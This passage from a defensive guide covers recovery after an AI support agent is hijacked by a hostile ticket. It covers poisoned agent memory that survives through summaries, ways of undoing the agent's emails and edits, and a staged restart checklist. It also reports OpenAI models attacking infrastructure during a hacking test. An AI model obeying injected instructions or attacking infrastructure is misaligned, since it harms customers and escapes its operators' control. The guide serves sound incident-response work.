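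Deleting the bad entry may not be enough either, because agents often write summaries of what they have stored, and these can retain the deleted information. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a secret, letting the memory software build a summary, and then deleting the original record. One direct question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, while matched agents that had never seen it never produced it. In another test, only the secret's parts and a public rule for combining them survived, and three models still reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases.

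The main result is not surprising, since the summaries were word-for-word copies. The more useful finding is that removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero. This worked because the researchers had a complete log of each summary's sources, which many real agents lack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that bad content can also return from search indexes and from copies passed to other agents.

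Knowing where a memory came from also helps more than scanning its wording. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, reports a test with 30 planted entries. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of bad entries removed and the share of useful ones kept, multiplied by a measure of whether the bad content stays away. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Standard content detectors scored only 0.036, because they look for typical attack phrases and leaked passwords, and a plausible false fact contains neither. Every automatic method that kept the rest of the memory failed on entries that mixed a true fact with a hostile instruction, so a person has to read those. The developers were testing their own format, though the finding about mixed entries is unfavorable to it.

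A gentler method is to make the agent gradually ignore suspicious memories. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, slightly disturb the numerical form of each memory and measure how stable it remains. Over repeated rounds, they reduce the weight of the unstable ones, which makes the agent less likely to retrieve them. The method cut the success of one type of attack by more than 95%. It seems better suited to routine maintenance than to a restart after a known attack, because the bad memories remain in storage and lose their influence only gradually. It also assumes that only a small fraction of memories are malicious.

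Larkfield can avoid most of this by starting its agents with empty memories. The customer records are in the database, so the agents would lose little beyond some habits of phrasing. A company whose agent has a year of useful notes would do better to restore a version of them from before the attack and add back later entries only when it trusts their source. Both companies also have to remove the hostile ticket and any copies from the documents their agents search.

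### Undoing what the agent did

Replacing a compromised agent with a clean one doesn't undo the damage the first one caused. Larkfield's support agent took 450 actions before it was isolated, and the engineer has to go through them by type.

| What the agent did | Number | What Larkfield can do now | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets and customer records | 340 | List whose records the agent read | Any disclosure, if the details then left in an email |
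| Edited tickets | 70 | Restore the earlier text | Anything staff did because of the wrong text |
| Sent emails | 38 | Send corrections and warn affected customers | The recipients' knowledge of what they read |
| Proposed code changes | 2 | Reject them | Nothing, if no engineer had accepted them |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must already have the power to restore that state, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help and agreed with only about half of the labels in it. When he disagreed, he usually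 put the tool in a less reversible class.

Restoring the whole ticket system to 9:59 would undo all 70 edits at once, but it would also erase everything that dentists and staff have written since. In Waghmare and Sufi's demonstration with text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but destroyed a colleague's later work. Merging the versions kept both the original text and the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Larkfield should likewise restore a ticket automatically if nobody has touched it since, and give the rest to staff.

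Researchers have built agents that prepare to undo their own actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. For each step, SagaLLM writes a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a list of every action taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third, Planarian, which saves copies of local files and records compensating actions for changes on other computers. Planarian's rollback works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed, and nothing can compensate for some actions, such as telling a stranger a patient's name.

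Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered reversing effects outside the agent. After a suspected attack, the list of actions to undo should come from the outside services' logs rather than the agent's own record.

### When the agent resumes its old task

A restarted agent may also resume an unfinished task and repeat a step that has already been carried out. Suppose the support agent sent an email at 10:14 and was cut off before the provider confirmed it. The task is still marked unfinished when the agent is restored, so it sends the email again. Many services recognise an exact repeat and ignore it, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new. The safe approach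 is to check what the service has already done before letting the agent retry anything.

*AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that returns an agent's working text and its environment to the same earlier checkpoint. The system also gives the restored agent information from its previous attempts. This information should help after an ordinary mistake, but after a hijacking it could include the attacker's instructions.

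Larkfield should cancel all unfinished tasks and have a person reopen the ones that customers still need. A person should also handle the half-finished account merge, because a new agent told to merge the accounts might not detect that some appointments have already moved.

### OpenAI's conditions for bringing models back

OpenAI was much more careful the second time it brought systems back than it was on 7 July. Besides shutting down the research models, it removed the available copies from their original locations. It now decides separately whether to re-enable each workload, meaning one kind of job, such as a training run or a particular test. Guardrails cover each workload's environment, network, prompt, monitoring and review.

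OpenAI doesn't specify these, but its other changes suggest what some of them involve. High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a store of saved pages. The prompt matters because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. Instructions can still fail, so it makes sense to treat the prompt as one condition among several.

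The hacking test stayed off, and OpenAI did not automatically clear its lower-risk security tests to resume. This staged return is sensible, because a safe result for one job is weak evidence that another job with different tools is safe. The main weakness is that OpenAI has published no pass mark for any of the conditions, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it requires.

### Change Healthcare's customers

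When other companies have cut their links to a compromised system, its owner can't end the isolation alone. In 2024, Change Healthcare's customers had to decide for themselves about their connections to its systems, often with little information. The American Hospital Association (2024) advised hospitals deciding whether to connect or reconnect to consider the disruption that cutting off unaffected Change systems might cause.

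That disruption was severe because the company was the main source of more than 100 critical functions in US health care, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. The association's *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity* describes a March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, in which 74% reported a direct effect on patient care and 94% reported a financial one.

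Customers nevertheless wanted proof before they reconnected. On 19 March, health trade groups asked for "strong, independent, and written attestation" that the affected technology was safe, in a letter published by ACHP (2024), an association of health plans. A week later CHIME (2024), which represents hospital technology chiefs, listed what its members still needed to know:

- whether outside assessors had confirmed that reconnecting was safe, and where to get their reports
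- which new controls would prevent another attack
- whether hospitals would be liable if more weaknesses came to light after they reconnected
- how Change would bring customers back, and whether it would limit their access at first

Becker's *Change Healthcare restores Amazon cloud services after cyberattack* reports that Change rebuilt its login services on a new network and restored applications gradually. UnitedHealth Group promised that no service would return until several parties had scanned it, an outside firm was monitoring it, and either Mandiant or Palo Alto Networks, both security companies, had cleared it. Another firm tried to break into the internet-facing parts. Customers could request the supporting documents, but CHIME found that many hospitals didn't know they existed.

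In mid-April, eight weeks after the shutdown, some Blue Cross Blue Shield health insurers were reconnecting to individual applications while others still refused. Becker's *Some Blues not reconnecting to Change Healthcare, BCBS Association says* reports that the insurers still refusing wanted detailed, independent assurances for each system. Their caution was expensive but reasonable. Mandiant and Palo Alto were clearing systems they had helped rebuild, so their approval was useful but not fully independent. No assessor can promise that a system has no undiscovered flaws, so liability mattered too.

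A supplier can shorten this delay by sending its evidence to every customer before they ask. If dental practices cut their links to Larkfield, it should send them a page stating when the compromise began, which systems it reached, the date of the backup, which credentials Larkfield has replaced and who checked the work. Each practice could then decide which links to restore first.

### Larkfield's restart checklist

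OpenAI advises companies to document "what is required to resume operation" for every agent before an incident. Larkfield's procedure first restores the connections that can do the least harm. A director who has read the engineer's findings approves each stage, and the engineer can close any connection again without asking for approval.

| Connection, in order of opening | Larkfield opens it when | Finding that keeps it closed |
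|---|---|---|
| Log storage | The rebuilt server sends complete records | Any unexplained gap in the logs |
| Model supplier | The agents have empty memories and a new key, and have passed a test on old tickets | An agent obeys an instruction hidden in a test ticket |
| Ticket system, reading only | The hostile ticket is gone and the supplier has deleted its copy of the old token | Someone tries the old token and nobody knows how they got it |
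| Customer database, reading only | Each agent has its own account and password | An unknown database account, or searches that match no ticket |
| Email | A person approves every message | A queued message or forwarding rule that nobody can explain |
| Code host | An engineer has reviewed every change proposed since the compromise began | An accepted change that nobody remembers approving |
| Merging customer accounts | Staff have repaired the split accounts, and each merge now happens as a whole or not at all | Any appointment still missing or duplicated |

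Larkfield has cancelled the old ticket token, so an attempt to use it would fail. But the attempt would show that somebody has obtained a copy and might get the new token the same way. The engineer should therefore ask the ticket provider to report any such attempts for at least a month.

The agents begin with 10 tickets, then 50, then the normal daily load of 400. Staff release the backlog gradually so that old tickets don't overload the system or hide a new problem. For the first two weeks, the monitoring software pages the engineer on weaker evidence than usual.

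She may never find out why the agent sent those emails. In that case, Larkfield can reconnect the agents to the ticket system and let them draft replies, but keep blocking their access to the customer database, email and code host. The two support employees would look up customers and send the messages themselves. They would answer fewer tickets, but an agent that misbehaved again could do little more than write a bad draft.
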